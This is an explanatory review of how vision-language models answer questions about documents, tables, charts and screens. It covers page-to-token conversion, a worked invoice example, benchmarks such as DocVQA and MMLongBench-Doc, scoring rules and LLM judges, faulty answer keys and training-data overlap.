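# Question answering over documents, tables, infographics and screens: what the benchmarks test and where vision-language models fail

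## What a model must do to answer a question about a page

Document question answering is the task of using a document's contents to answer a question asked in ordinary language. The document may be a one-page form, a financial table, an infographic, a hundred-page PDF or the screen of an app. Even looking up the amount due on an invoice takes several skills, though a clerk uses them without noticing. *A Survey on MLLM-based Visually Rich Document Understanding* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces the software back to hand-written rules, which failed abruptly on unforeseen layouts. General-purpose models, which need no such rules, are now used for much of this work.

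The usual tool is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (Ak, Mohta and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a visual encoder joined to a language model, so that a single network handles both kinds of input. An older tool, optical character recognition (OCR) software, turns an image of text into machine-readable text that a person can search and copy.

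### Two routes from page to answer

An OCR pipeline extracts the text of a page and gives only that text to a language model. Direct reading gives the page image to a vision-language model, with no separate extraction step.

Benkirane, Asenov and colleagues (2026) compare the two routes in *DISCO*. They credit OCR pipelines with decades of refinement in text recognition and with handling long documents efficiently. But the extracted plain text may no longer show which number in a table stood under which heading, and it usually omits marks such as a red dot in the margin. Direct reading keeps layout and colour, but fine print requires a high-resolution image, and where the print is unclear a VLM may write text that is not on the page. Ding and colleagues add that extraction errors accumulate in OCR pipelines, especially with handwriting and poor scans, and that the high-resolution images used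 in direct reading produce very long inputs that developers then have to compress.

VLMs now do much of the text extraction in OCR pipelines. These pipelines differ from direct reading in that the model that answers the question does not receive the page's pixels. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extraction systems that work in stages. One component finds the text blocks, tables and figures, specialist models transcribe each block, and a last component puts the results in reading order. If the first component cuts a table in half, the later ones can rarely repair it. Other extractors convert the whole page image to structured text in one step.

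Commercial services often give the model both an image of the page and its text. According to Anthropic's *PDF support* guide for Claude, the service converts each page of an uploaded PDF into an image and supplies the extracted text alongside it. Gemini also adds the text embedded in the file to the page image at several settings, according to Google's *Media resolution* guide. A scan has no embedded text unless someone has run OCR on it. A model that does well on digital PDFs may therefore be relying on that text, and it might not score as well on photographs of the same pages.

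### How a page becomes visual tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an image must be converted into a similar form. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that has three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers, called features, for each patch. A merger then compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token. The language model takes the visual tokens together with the tokens of the question and writes its answer.

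The area of the page that one visual token covers depends on the patch size. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on a model for consumer hardware, patches measure 14 by 14 pixels, so each visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels after the two-by-two merge. Anthropic's *Vision* guide also gives 28 by 28 pixels per token for current Claude models. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for its recent models.

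An A4 page is 8.27 by 11.69 inches. At 144 dots per inch, the resolution Ak and colleagues settled on after trying a range, it becomes an image of about 1,191 by 1,684 pixels. With tokens of 28 by 28 pixels, and with partly filled cells at the edges counted as whole ones, the page takes

⌈1,191 / 28⌉ × ⌈1,684 / 28⌉ = 43 × 61 = 2,623 visual tokens,

or a little over 2,500 if one simply divides the areas. The same page takes 2,014 patches of 32 by 32.

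A point is 1/72 of an inch, so 6-point type at this resolution is 12 pixels high, and a digit is about 7 pixels wide. One visual token can then cover about four digits on each of two closely set lines. In a dense table, a single token may have to represent parts of two amounts from different rows.

A finer scan helps only up to a point, since doubling the resolution quadruples the number of tokens. At 300 dots per inch, the same A4 page would need about 11,200. Developers therefore limit the visual tokens per image to 4,096 for Muse Glimmer, 4,784 for Claude 4.7 and later models, and 1,568 for earlier Claude models. By default, an image above the limit is shrunk without warning before the model receives it. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch. The page would need 2,145 tokens, so a model with the 1,568-token limit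 gets a version of 924 by 1,307 pixels, in which 6-point type is about 9 pixels high.

In the Qwen models, the number of tokens grows with the area of the image, while in Google's Gemma 4 and Gemini the user picks one of a few fixed token budgets (Alonso and Lapata, 2026, *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens*). Gemini's default for a PDF page is 560 tokens, and Google says a higher setting rarely improves text recognition on standard documents. Token counts can't be used to rank models from different makers, because their tokens hold different amounts of information.

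A model can also lose detail when the image has not been shrunk. The AllSpark team's *ResVision* (2026) traces this loss inside Qwen3.8, a model whose visual tokens each cover 32 by 32 pixels. One test photograph shows a shoe with four white stripes. At the original size, the stripes spanned two visual tokens, and the model counted three. Enlarging the whole photograph fourfold added no information but spread the stripes over eight tokens, and the model then counted four.

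The team also measured how fine a regular pattern could get before a simple decoder failed to reconstruct it from the finished tokens. The limit was a pattern that repeated about every 42 pixels. This cannot be a limit on legibility, because VLMs routinely read ordinary 11-point print at 144 dots per inch, which is only 22 pixels high. But it suggests why small differences between similar shapes may be lost, and it fits OpenAI's advice to enlarge small text before sending an image.

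A 100-page A4 document at 2,623 tokens per page comes to more than 260,000 tokens, which exceeds what many models accept. For those models, developers have to shrink the pages, send extracted text instead, or select a few pages, which may not include the ones needed to answer the question.

### One invoice, six steps

Suppose an office receives this invoice, dated 3 March 2026, with a coloured dot printed beside each line.

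| Dot | Item | Quantity | Unit price (€) | Line total (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Toner cartridges | 6 | 48.00 | 288.00 |
| Red | Copy paper, boxes | 10 | 23.50 | 235.00 |
| Green | Desk lamps | 3 | 31.00 | 93.00 |
| | Total | | | 616.00 |

Someone in the office asks how much is owed today on an invoice for goods that have arrived, and by what date it must be paid. A line of 6-point type at the foot of the page explains that green means delivered and red means on back order, payable on arrival. A shaded box higher up repeats last month's order, with toner at 240.00 and lamps at 62.00. The only entry under "Payment terms" is "as agreed". The right answer is 381.00 euros, with a note that the invoice gives no due date.

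The model has to read the text. If it misreads the toner's price of 288.00 as 238.00, it will give the wrong answer, 331.00, even if it does every later step correctly.

The model also has to find the relevant parts of the page, here the main table and the small line at the foot. If it uses the shaded box instead, it adds 240.00 and 62.00 and gets 302.00, which is wrong because those figures are for the right goods in a different month.

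Next, the model must align the row with the correct column. The toner row contains three numbers, and only the column heading shows which one is the line total. If the model reads one column too far to the left, it picks up the unit price, 48.00, and the sum falls to 141.00.

The model must also interpret marks and colours. Here it has to notice that each line has a dot, connect the dot with its explanation and leave out the paper. A model that ignores the dots reports the printed total, 616.00. An OCR pipeline almost inevitably makes this mistake, because the extracted text passed to the language model normally contains no trace of a coloured dot. A model that reads the page directly can get the right answer, though OpenAI warns that its models may struggle with graphs or text in which colours or line styles vary.

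After finding the right two amounts, the model must calculate the answer. If it drops one carry when adding 288.00 and 93.00, it gets 371.00 instead of 381.00. The arithmetic on an invoice is easy, but a question about a company's accounts may require calculating a percentage change between two years from figures whose scale (thousands or millions) appears only in the table's header.

The last step is to answer or to say that the answer is missing. The due date is not on the page, so the model should decline to answer that half of the question. Payment is commonly due in thirty days, so a model might well guess 2 April 2026, which would look like a fact from the invoice.

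A VLM need not carry out these steps in order or as separate operations. The list describes what a correct answer depends on. It condenses a taxonomy of eleven capabilities that *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional documents, uses to tag its questions. That taxonomy is more detailed in places. It separates simple tables from tables that run over several pages, and it has entries for reading order, for footnotes and cross-references, and for scan noise and text that a later amendment has replaced. It has no separate entry for calculation, although some of the questions require it.

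The wrong sums, 331.00, 302.00, 141.00, 616.00 and 371.00, are all ordinary amounts for an office invoice, and for most of them a reader can't tell from the number alone which step failed. Benkirane and colleagues make this complaint about benchmarks in general. A test that records only the final answer cannot show whether the system missed the text, misunderstood the layout or reasoned badly. To find out, a tester has to examine the intermediate text or build questions that isolate one step.

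### How a benchmark is made

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Its makers collect page images or files and questions about them, then record a reference answer to each question. The scoring rule may require an exact match, give credit for nearly identical spelling, accept numbers within a set margin or use another language model to judge the answer.

How a benchmark selects questions matters as much as how it marks answers. For GDP.pdf, professionals submitted documents and questions from their own work. Garre and colleagues rejected any question that a model could answer from general knowledge, because it would test memory rather than reading. They also tried each candidate question on several leading models and kept it only if at least two made a serious error. This makes the test demanding, but its scores can't be used to estimate how often a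 model errs on a firm's everyday paperwork. A benchmark without this filter may contain many easy questions and make models look better than they are on hard ones.

Benchmarks also differ in how much of the work their makers have done for the model. Many supply a single table or chart cut out of its document. TableVQA-Bench does this with tables, and ChartQA, ChartQAPro and CharXiv do it with charts. TAT-QA, FinQA and MultiHiertt supply financial tables and paragraphs as text, so the model doesn't have to read an image. TAT-DQA has questions like those in TAT-QA, but about document pages. DocVQA and InfographicVQA use a whole page or infographic, ScreenQA uses a phone screen, and ScreenSpot-Pro uses a desktop screen on which the model must point to an element.

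Multi-page tests also require the model to search for evidence. MP-DocVQA, SlideVQA and DUDE use documents or slide decks of moderate length, while MMLongBench-Doc and LongDocURL use long ones. Ak and colleagues report that MMLongBench-Doc contains 135 PDFs and that the evidence for a question may be on one page, several pages or none.

Cropping the invoice to the table removes the shaded box, so the model can no longer use last month's figures. It also removes the explanation of the dots, so a question that could be answered from the full page becomes unanswerable. A crop is better than the full page for testing whether a model can align rows and columns, because fewer other things can go wrong, but it offers little evidence about whether the same model would have found the right table in a hundred-page file.

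Large counts in the table below are rounded. Each count includes the training split if the data set has one, so published scores are usually based on fewer questions.

| Benchmark | Year | Material | Questions | Step mainly tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 2021 | Single scanned pages | 50,000 | Reading text |
| TableVQA-Bench | 2024 | Single table images | 1,500 | Aligning tables |
| TAT-QA | 2021 | Financial tables and paragraphs, as text | 16,600 | Calculating |
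| FinQA | 2021 | Financial tables and paragraphs, as text | 8,300 | Calculating |
| MultiHiertt | 2022 | Several financial tables with text | 10,400 | Calculating |
| TAT-DQA | 2022 | Pages of financial reports | 16,600 | Calculating |
| InfographicVQA | 2022 | Infographics | 30,000 | Interpreting graphics |
| ChartQA | 2022 | Single charts | 32,700 | Interpreting graphics |
| CharXiv | 2024 | Charts from scientific papers | 11,600 | Interpreting graphics |
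| ChartQAPro | 2025 | Varied charts and dashboards | 1,900 | Interpreting graphics |
| ScreenQA | 2022 | Phone app screens | 86,000 | Reading text |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 2025 | Desktop screens | 1,600 instructions | Element location |
| MP-DocVQA | 2023 | Multi-page scans | 46,000 | Finding evidence |
| SlideVQA | 2023 | Slide decks | 14,500 | Finding evidence |
| DUDE | 2023 | Varied multi-page documents | 41,500 | Finding evidence, declining |
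| MMLongBench-Doc | 2024 | Long PDFs | 1,082 | Finding evidence, declining |
| LongDocURL | 2025 | Long PDFs | 2,325 | Finding evidence |
| GDP.pdf | 2026 | Original professional PDFs | 100 | Several steps at once |

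## How answers are scored and how scoring goes wrong

A benchmark score depends on the model's answers and on the rule that turns them into points. Most rules compare each answer with the benchmark's reference answer, or key. A rule can accept wrong answers and reject right ones, and sometimes the key is wrong.

### Comparing strings of characters

The simplest rule, exact match, gives a point only if the answer and the key are the same string. It works well where only a few answers are possible. *ChartQAPro* (2025), a benchmark of varied charts and dashboards, uses it for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It is too strict for free-form answers, because "1358000" does not match "1,358,000".

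DocVQA and InfographicVQA use average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS) instead, so that one misread letter does not cost a model the whole question. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Vu, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images*, give the usual formula. For an answer a and a key k,

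NL(a, k) = Levenshtein distance between a and k ÷ length of the longer string

s(a, k) = 1 − NL(a, k) if NL(a, k) < 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

If a question has several accepted keys, only the best match counts. ANLS is the average of s over all questions. Researchers often multiply it by 100, as *Keep Images in Sight* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does for DocVQA.

Suppose the key is 1,358,000, which has nine characters including the commas. The wrong answer 1,338,000 differs in one of them, so its NL is 1/9 and it scores 0.89. The sentence "The total was 1,358,000 dollars" is correct, but it has 31 characters, and turning it into the key takes 22 deletions. Its NL is 22/31, or 0.71, which is over the threshold, so it scores 0.

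ANLS suits names because a reader can usually guess the right word despite one wrong letter. A reader can't guess the right number when a digit is wrong, but ANLS still gives partial credit. The right answer to the invoice question in the previous section was 381.00. The wrong sums 371.00 and 331.00 would score 0.83 each, while 302.00 and 141.00 would score 0.67. Of the wrong answers, only the printed total, 616.00, would score 0.

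Testers avoid the problem with full sentences by telling the model what format to use. In *Unchecked and Overlooked* (2025), a study of forms with checkboxes, the prompt told models not to write a sentence and to give the value as a list. The scorer used ANLS*, a variant of ANLS that can handle lists. A model that doesn't follow such instructions still loses points for its format, even if it has read the form correctly. OCRBench, a text-recognition benchmark, gives a point whenever the key appears anywhere in the answer, according to *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025). This method accepts full sentences, but it would also accept an answer that listed every number on the page.

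ANLS is close to useless when the reference answers are whole paragraphs, as they are in CiteVQA. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) compares ANLS with a language model judge's scores on that benchmark. Across 13 test conditions, ANLS ranged from 0.0 to 8.7 out of 100, while the judge's scores ranged from 37 to 92. Qwen3.5-27B received 91.8 from the judge and an ANLS of 0.0.

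ANLS can also mislead developers during training. *Synthetic Document Question Answering in Hungarian* (2025) found that ANLS rose in every training experiment, even when the models' accuracy fell. String similarity also cannot distinguish an answer that a reader could trace to the page from one the model invented, as *Where is this coming from?* (2025) points out.

### Tolerances for numbers

Reading a value off a chart's axis is partly guesswork, so chart benchmarks usually score numbers by relaxed accuracy. ChartQA's version accepts a number v for a key k if

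|v − k| ÷ |k| ≤ 0.05

and requires an exact match for text. *ChartAgent* (2025) lists PlotQA, ChartBench and several others that use the same 5% margin.

The margin is a percentage of the correct answer, which makes it far too wide for years. If the correct answer is 2019, 5% is about 101 years, so any year from 1919 to 2119 passes. ChartQA makes no exception for years, but ChartQAPro requires an exact match for them. *EvoChart* (2024), another chart benchmark, labels each question strict or flexible. It allows no margin on strict questions, which ask for something printed on the chart, and keeps the 5% for flexible ones, which ask for a value the reader has to estimate.

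That division makes sense because a reader who can see a printed number has no reason to be 5% off. ChartQA's rule gives full marks to 1,338,000, which is within 1.5% of the correct answer, and would also accept 371.00, the invoice sum with the dropped carry.

A 5% tolerance seems to be more than people need, even for estimated values. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) found that human estimates from charts without printed values stayed within 2%, and based its tolerance on that result.

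Any purely relative margin also allows larger errors on larger values. If a chart's bars run from 2 to 98, a 5% margin allows an error of 4.9 on the tallest bar but only 0.1 on the shortest, though the model reads both against the same axis. *ParseBench-2* (2026), which scores the conversion of whole charts into data, has a better rule for unlabelled charts. It allows an error of 2% of the range of the values, or 1% of the value itself if that is larger. In this example, the allowance is 1.92 for both bars.

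The table below shows how these rules score several answers when the answer key is 1,358,000. The relaxed accuracy scores assume that the scorer extracts the digits and ignores any surrounding words.

| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | ANLS | Relaxed accuracy | Key appears in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,358,000 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1358000 | Yes | 0 | 0.78 | 1 | 0 |
| The total was 1,358,000 dollars | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
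| 1.358 million | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,338,000 | No | 0 | 0.89 | 1 | 0 |

ANLS scores the one wrong answer higher than three of the four correct ones. "1.358 million" is a problem because of its scale. The scorer for TAT-QA, a benchmark of financial tables and paragraphs, takes scale into account.

### Judges and rubrics

A person could easily grade any of those five answers, and a language model usually can too. An LLM judge typically receives the question, the answer key and the model's answer, and decides whether the answer means the same as the key.

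MMLongBench-Doc, a test on long PDFs, originally used GPT-4o to extract a short answer from each response and a program to compare that answer with the key as a string. "Operating Activities" was marked wrong because the key was "Operations activities", and "-60.3%" was marked wrong because the key was "60.3% decrease". *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) replaced the string comparison with a language-model judge that reads the full response. The judge is instructed to ignore differences in wording, separators and list order, but to reject a different value, a list with missing or extra members, or an answer that hedges by naming many candidates.

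Zhang's judge works without the document and must treat the answer key as correct. A judge that reads the PDF has to handle scans and garbled text, and if it fails to find a passage, it may wrongly report a fabrication. But without the document, the judge can't detect a wrong key or check anything in the response that goes beyond the key.

Some questions can't be scored against a short answer key, so GDP.pdf, the benchmark of professional documents, has a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each question. Garre and colleagues rejected ANLS because a list of companies can match the key almost word for word and still include a company that a footnote disqualifies. Their judge receives one criterion at a time, without the PDF or the reference answer, so that the reference cannot bias its verdict.

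If a response meets m of a question's K criteria, its rubric score is m/K. The strict pass rate is the share of responses that meet all K. A rubric for the invoice might require the amount 381.00, the exclusion of the undelivered paper and a statement that the invoice gives no due date. A response that met the first two criteria but invented a due date would have a rubric score of 0.67 and fail the strict test. Strict pass rates fall quickly as rubrics grow. A model that meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 59% of questions with five criteria.

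### How far judges agree

Judges make mistakes as well, and the choice of model matters. *TestHallVQA* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific exams, compared four LLM judges with two human annotators and found strong agreement for all but the smallest judge, Qwen3-8B. *CUS-QA* (2025) tests local knowledge rather than document reading, using both text-only questions and questions about images. Its judges' verdicts on single answers correlated with human verdicts at about 0.6 to 0.8, higher than any string metric. When scores were averaged over whole systems, the best judge's correlation with people was above 0.95 in most conditions for text questions. A judge can therefore rank systems well while getting a fair number of individual answers wrong.

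Judges also differ in strictness. For the Hungarian documents, GPT-4o graded answers more harshly than people did, and Llama 3.1 405B's grades were closer to theirs.

The most detailed comparison on documents is in *SynthDocBench* (Verma, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 200 artificial reports. GPT-5 marked each answer from 0 to 10, and 6 or more counted as correct. Two other judges then also marked the answers from two of the tested models.

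| Judge | GPT-4o's answers correct | Qwen3-VL-235B's answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.1% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.1% | 74.2% |

As judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave scores within 3.5 points of each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far more lenient, and on questions that combined several pieces of evidence its pass rate was 24 to 27 points higher than GPT-5's. Verma and colleagues dropped it as a judge for that reason, but they compared it with GPT-5 rather than with human marking, and GPT-5 and Gemini could share a bias even though they agree.

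All three judges put Qwen3-VL-235B ahead by 20 points or more. Two models that far apart are weak evidence for Verma and colleagues' conclusion that their rankings are robust to the choice of judge. Under GPT-5, GPT-4o led InternVL3-78B by only 0.3 points, and another judge could easily reverse that order. Comparing scores from different judges is even less reliable. GPT-5.4 scored 42.3% under GPT-5, so GPT-4o, an older model, would appear to beat it by ten points if Claude had marked GPT-4o's answers.

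Switching from a string rule to a judge can also change rankings. When Vu and colleagues scored the same DocVQA answers both ways, Qwen2.5-VL led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 94.0 to 93.2 under ANLS, but Gemini led by 93.0 to 92.8 under the judge. This is weak evidence that Gemini was better, because the judge was Qwen3-8B, the model that did poorly in TestHallVQA. But the reversal suggests that a gap of under a point on DocVQA is too small to support a ranking.

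On ChartQA the change was much larger. Gemini rose from 46% under relaxed accuracy to 56% under the judge, while the small model Phi-4-multimodal fell from 84% to 77%. The judge accepted only exact numbers, which should have lowered most models' scores. Gemini's rise suggests that relaxed accuracy had marked many of its correct answers wrong because of their wording.

### When the key is wrong

A benchmark with wrong answer keys gives unreliable scores, however good the judge is. In August 2026, Zhang published corrections to 106 of the 1,082 annotations in MMLongBench-Doc. The corrections came from an audit of questions that one document system had answered confidently but scored zero on. In many of these cases, the system's answer was right or at least as defensible as the key.

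| Problem | Annotations |
|---|---|
| The key is not what the document says | 26 |
| The question has a mistake, such as the wrong page or year | 19 |
| The question has two defensible readings and the key fits only one | 19 |
| The key leaves out items or an equally correct form of the answer | 16 |
| The key is "Not answerable", but the document has the answer | 14 |
| The data set contains the wrong document, so nobody can answer | 10 |
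| The key gives an answer that the document does not support | 2 |

Models make many of these annotation mistakes too. One annotator counted the wrapped lines of a troubleshooting table as separate entries and recorded 17 instead of 15. Others copied a value from the row next to the right one, or multiplied a percentage of internet users by the total number of people surveyed. Amazon's allowance for returned goods fell from 156 to 62 between 2016 and 2017, a change of −60.3%, but the minus sign was missing from the answer key. One question asked for a ratio for the packaging company Amcor, although the document was a Best Buy report and the recorded answer was Best Buy's ratio.

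Zhang changed the question rather than the answer in 38 cases. For example, a question about a company's "total debt" has several right answers, depending on whether one includes leases and short-term borrowing. Zhang first added the words "all debt plus all lease liabilities", but a note in the filing disclosed another $41 million of short-term borrowing, which is also debt. The final version specifies which balance sheet lines to add.

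No answer could earn credit on six of the original questions. For example, the scoring program stopped with an error where it expected a whole number but the answer key was "21%".

The answer keys are also inconsistent about absent items. Of the 287 questions that begin "how many", 14 have the key 0 for something absent, such as tigers or blue arrows. Another 56 have the key "Not answerable", including some of nearly the same form. For one brochure, the key is zero for both dogs and cats on one page but "Not answerable" for people with sunglasses on another. A system can therefore read a page correctly and still be marked wrong, on the 56 if it says "none" and on the 14 if it declines to answer.

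Zhang's remedy was to let some keys accept both "none" and a refusal to answer, but only if the item in question could have been there and a reader can verify that it isn't. A street photograph in one document shows three cars and a truck but no bicycle, so "none" is a fair answer. If a question refers to a Figure 10 that the paper does not have, answering "none" claims too much, and the system should decline. A review of all 208 unanswerable questions changed 14 keys in this way. For one other question, the answer looked like an empty set through two rounds of review, until a program found that the set had one member. Such errors matter because a key that is too lenient will keep accepting a wrong answer without anyone noticing.

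Wrong answer keys lower the scores of the best systems most. Suppose that 10 keys in 100 are wrong. A system that gets 90% of the questions right will score about 81, losing nine points. A system that gets 30% right will score about 27, losing only three, because it would have failed most of the questions with wrong keys anyway. A perfect system would score 90, which an observer might well mistake for the limit of current models. The gap between strong and weak systems can shrink further if a weaker system reads from the neighbouring row by mistake, as the annotator did, and gets a point for it.

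Zhang looked where errors were likely, and nobody has checked a random sample, so the figure of 106 in 1,082 (about 10%) is not the benchmark's error rate. Zhang did not fully audit the questions that ask for counts or lists. In about 95 of those, a capable system's answer differed from the key, but Zhang could not prove the key wrong. The true number of faulty annotations is probably higher than 106, but by an unknown amount.

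There is also a possible conflict of interest. Zhang gives PageIndex as an affiliation, an account named VectifyAI hosts the corrected data, and the paper neither names the audited system nor includes a statement of competing interests. If the system belongs to the same business, the corrections would tend to favour it, since they remove errors that lowered its score but leave those that lowered only its rivals' scores. Zhang has published every change next to the original annotation, nearly always with the supporting page or arithmetic, so readers can check for bias. The revised benchmark has 1,071 questions on 134 documents. The audited system scores higher on it than on the original, and scores on the two versions are not comparable.

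### Label errors in other benchmarks

*DatBench* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, offers a rougher check on several other benchmarks. The team ran 27 small VLMs (1 to 10 billion parameters) and collected every question that all of them got wrong. They then gave GPT-5.2 these questions with the answer key, and it flagged for removal any that were ambiguous, had a wrong key or came with an image too blurred to read.

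| Benchmark | Questions | All models wrong | Removed | Share of all questions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 5,349 | 6 | 2 | 0.04% |
| InfographicVQA | 2,801 | 37 | 12 | 0.4% |
| ChartQA | 2,500 | 57 | 36 | 1.4% |
| CharXiv, reasoning questions | 1,000 | 69 | 23 | 2.3% |
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 | 693 | 335 | 17.2% |

If GPT-5.2's verdicts are correct, the shares in the last column are minimums, because the method misses any wrong answer key that at least one of the 27 models matched. But GPT-5.2 may have thrown out some questions that were merely hard, and DatBench accepts that risk. DatBench did not examine TAT-QA.

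GPT-5.2 labeled as faulty nearly half of the ChartQAPro questions that every model got wrong. If all 335 of the questions it flagged are unusable, a perfect system would score only about 83%. People scored 85%, which fits that estimate, although misreading charts could also explain some of their errors.

Benchmarks that keep only the questions models fail are especially prone to wrong answer keys. A strong model may fail a question because the key is wrong, so this filter keeps bad keys along with hard questions. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reviews the evidence from image classification, where pictures that every model gets wrong are disproportionately mislabelled or impossible to classify. GDP.pdf filters its questions this way. To guard against bad keys, Garre and colleagues check that the reference answer passes its own rubric and that a deliberately bad answer fails. These checks would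 catch a badly written criterion, but not a fact that the expert had misread.

Scoring can also miss errors when it checks only a few values per item. The first version of ParseBench tested about ten values per chart, or 13% of all plotted values. According to *ParseBench-2*, some of the first version's answer keys held the value of a neighbouring bar.

### Test items in the training data

A model may also score well by reproducing memorized answers, without reading the page, if the benchmark's pages were in its training data.

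Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025), in *FineVision*, used software that detects copied images to compare open training sets with the images of 66 benchmarks. In three widely used sets (The Cauldron, LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian-7M), between 2.15% and 3.05% of the images also appeared in a benchmark. The figure for their own set, FineVision, was 1.02%.

A small model with 460 million parameters scored lower when trained on each set without the matching images than with them. Its average score on 11 benchmarks, including DocVQA, InfographicVQA and ChartQA, fell by 2.7 to 3.7 points for the three older sets and by 1.6 points for FineVision. These drops are larger than the gaps between many models ranked next to each other on DocVQA.

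The drop may overstate the role of memorization. The software compared images but not questions, and Wiedmann and colleagues caution that a match does not prove contamination. An image that closely resembles a test form may show a different form with the same layout, and removing it discards legitimate training data. The team released FineVision with the matching images included, so developers who want scores unaffected by this overlap have to remove them themselves.

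*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a much lower figure. A filter removed 0.19% of a training corpus for overlap with 62 evaluations, and only 0.008% of the corpus overlapped with DocVQA. These percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of the training data, not of the test sets. In a corpus of ten million documents, 0.008% is 800 documents, which could cover a good part of DocVQA's test pages. Outsiders cannot run this check on a commercial model unless its maker shares the training data.

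Models can answer some questions without seeing the page or having memorized it. *DatBench* also tested its 27 models on each question without the image. Even on CharXiv, whose charts come from scientific papers, the models answered a large fraction of the descriptive questions correctly. *DatBench* discarded every such question that at least one model could answer without the image.

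## Reading the text: print, handwriting, scans and photographs

### DocVQA and its ceiling

DocVQA is the standard test of whether a model can read a page, but the best models now score so high that it barely separates them. *DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) uses 12,767 page images from 6,071 documents in an archive of papers from the tobacco, food, drug, fossil fuel and chemical industries. Most of the documents date from 1960 to 2000, and they include typewritten, printed and handwritten text.

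For each page, a remote worker wrote up to ten questions whose answers appear on the page word for word. A second worker then answered them without seeing the first worker's answers. If none of the answers to a question matched exactly, the researchers reviewed it and accepted, corrected or dropped it. The finished set has 50,000 questions, 5,188 of them in the test split. Many ask for a date, a title, a name or a total, and the average answer is about two words long.

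DocVQA's pages are cleaner than the archive they came from. Most of the archive's scans were converted to pure black and white, which damaged the print. Mathew and colleagues chose as few of these as they could so that poor images would not lower the scores. DocVQA is therefore a weak guide to how well a model reads bad scans.

Volunteers who answered the DocVQA test questions matched the reference answers exactly 94.36% of the time and scored 98.1 out of 100 on ANLS. The best system in the original study, a language model working from OCR text, scored 55.8% and 66.5. Verma and colleagues collected published DocVQA scores for newer models. The table below shows these scores next to the same models' accuracy on SynthDocBench, the group's own benchmark of artificial reports about 50 pages long.

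| Model | DocVQA | SynthDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 96.5 | 58.6% |
| InternVL3-78B | 95.1 | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.7 | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.4 | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.8 | 38.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.0 | 31.4% |

The small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on DocVQA, but on the long reports it answered 8% of the questions and Gemini answered 73%. Long reports require much more than reading, so this gap does not prove that the small model reads worse, but it does mean that a DocVQA score is no basis for choosing between the two. Small gaps in DocVQA scores are also partly luck, because with 5,188 questions, the choice of questions can easily move a score near 95 by half a point in either direction.

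An ANLS of 95 also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a model makes. A model could score 95 by getting 5% of the answers completely wrong and the rest right. If every answer were ten characters long, it could also score 95 by getting one character wrong in half of them, which would be disastrous for copying account numbers. A model that scores 96.5 is still below the human ANLS of 98.1. The human figure of 94.36% is an exact-match rate, so it isn't comparable.

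### Text extraction and answering, scored separately

DISCO, which Benkirane and colleagues released in March 2026, scores text extraction and answering separately, using at most 500 items from each data set. The team tested two commercial OCR products, Microsoft's Azure Document Intelligence and Mistral OCR, and three VLMs, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these VLMs is among the strongest today, and the gaps between the routes may be different with newer ones.

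Besides the OCR pipeline and direct reading, the team tried a two-stage method in which a VLM transcribes the page and a model then answers from the transcript alone. The scores below are the share of responses that contain the answer key.

| Material | OCR pipeline | VLM transcript, then answer | Direct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forms and letters (DocVQA) | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.908 |
| Infographics (InfographicVQA) | 0.754 | 0.711 | 0.785 |
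| Multi-page documents (DUDE) | 0.562 | 0.555 | 0.498 |

Direct reading scored higher on single pages, and the OCR pipeline scored higher on longer documents. Benkirane and colleagues conclude that the choice between them should depend on the documents' layout and complexity. The evidence for this is weak, because a three-point lead on 500 questions is only about 16 questions. The choice of OCR software mattered far more. The infographics score was 0.754 with Azure and 0.368 with Mistral.

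This scoring rule also favours long answers. Under ANLS, which penalises extra words, the OCR pipeline beat direct reading by 0.841 to 0.632 on forms and by 0.629 to 0.186 on infographics. Much of that reversal comes from wordy direct answers. On DocVQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's direct answers contained the reference answer 90% of the time but had an ANLS of only 0.066. On DUDE, wordiness may have helped the OCR pipeline instead. Its score of 0.562 came from a prompt whose responses had an ANLS of zero, so they were nothing like the short reference answers. Averaged over all the prompts, the pipeline led direct reading by only 0.514 to 0.493.

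DISCO reports that the text Azure extracted from the DocVQA pages contained the answer key for 87.1% of the questions, and that the best pipeline built on Azure gave a response containing the key for 87.6%. These similar rates suggest that the language model missed few answers present in the extracted text, and that most failures occurred during text extraction.

GPT-5 nano shows a different problem. When it read the page directly, its responses contained the key for 87.7% of the questions, but its transcripts of the same pages contained the key for only 44.8%. The model could evidently read most of the answers, but answering a question may require reading only one line, while a complete transcript requires reading the whole page without skipping anything.

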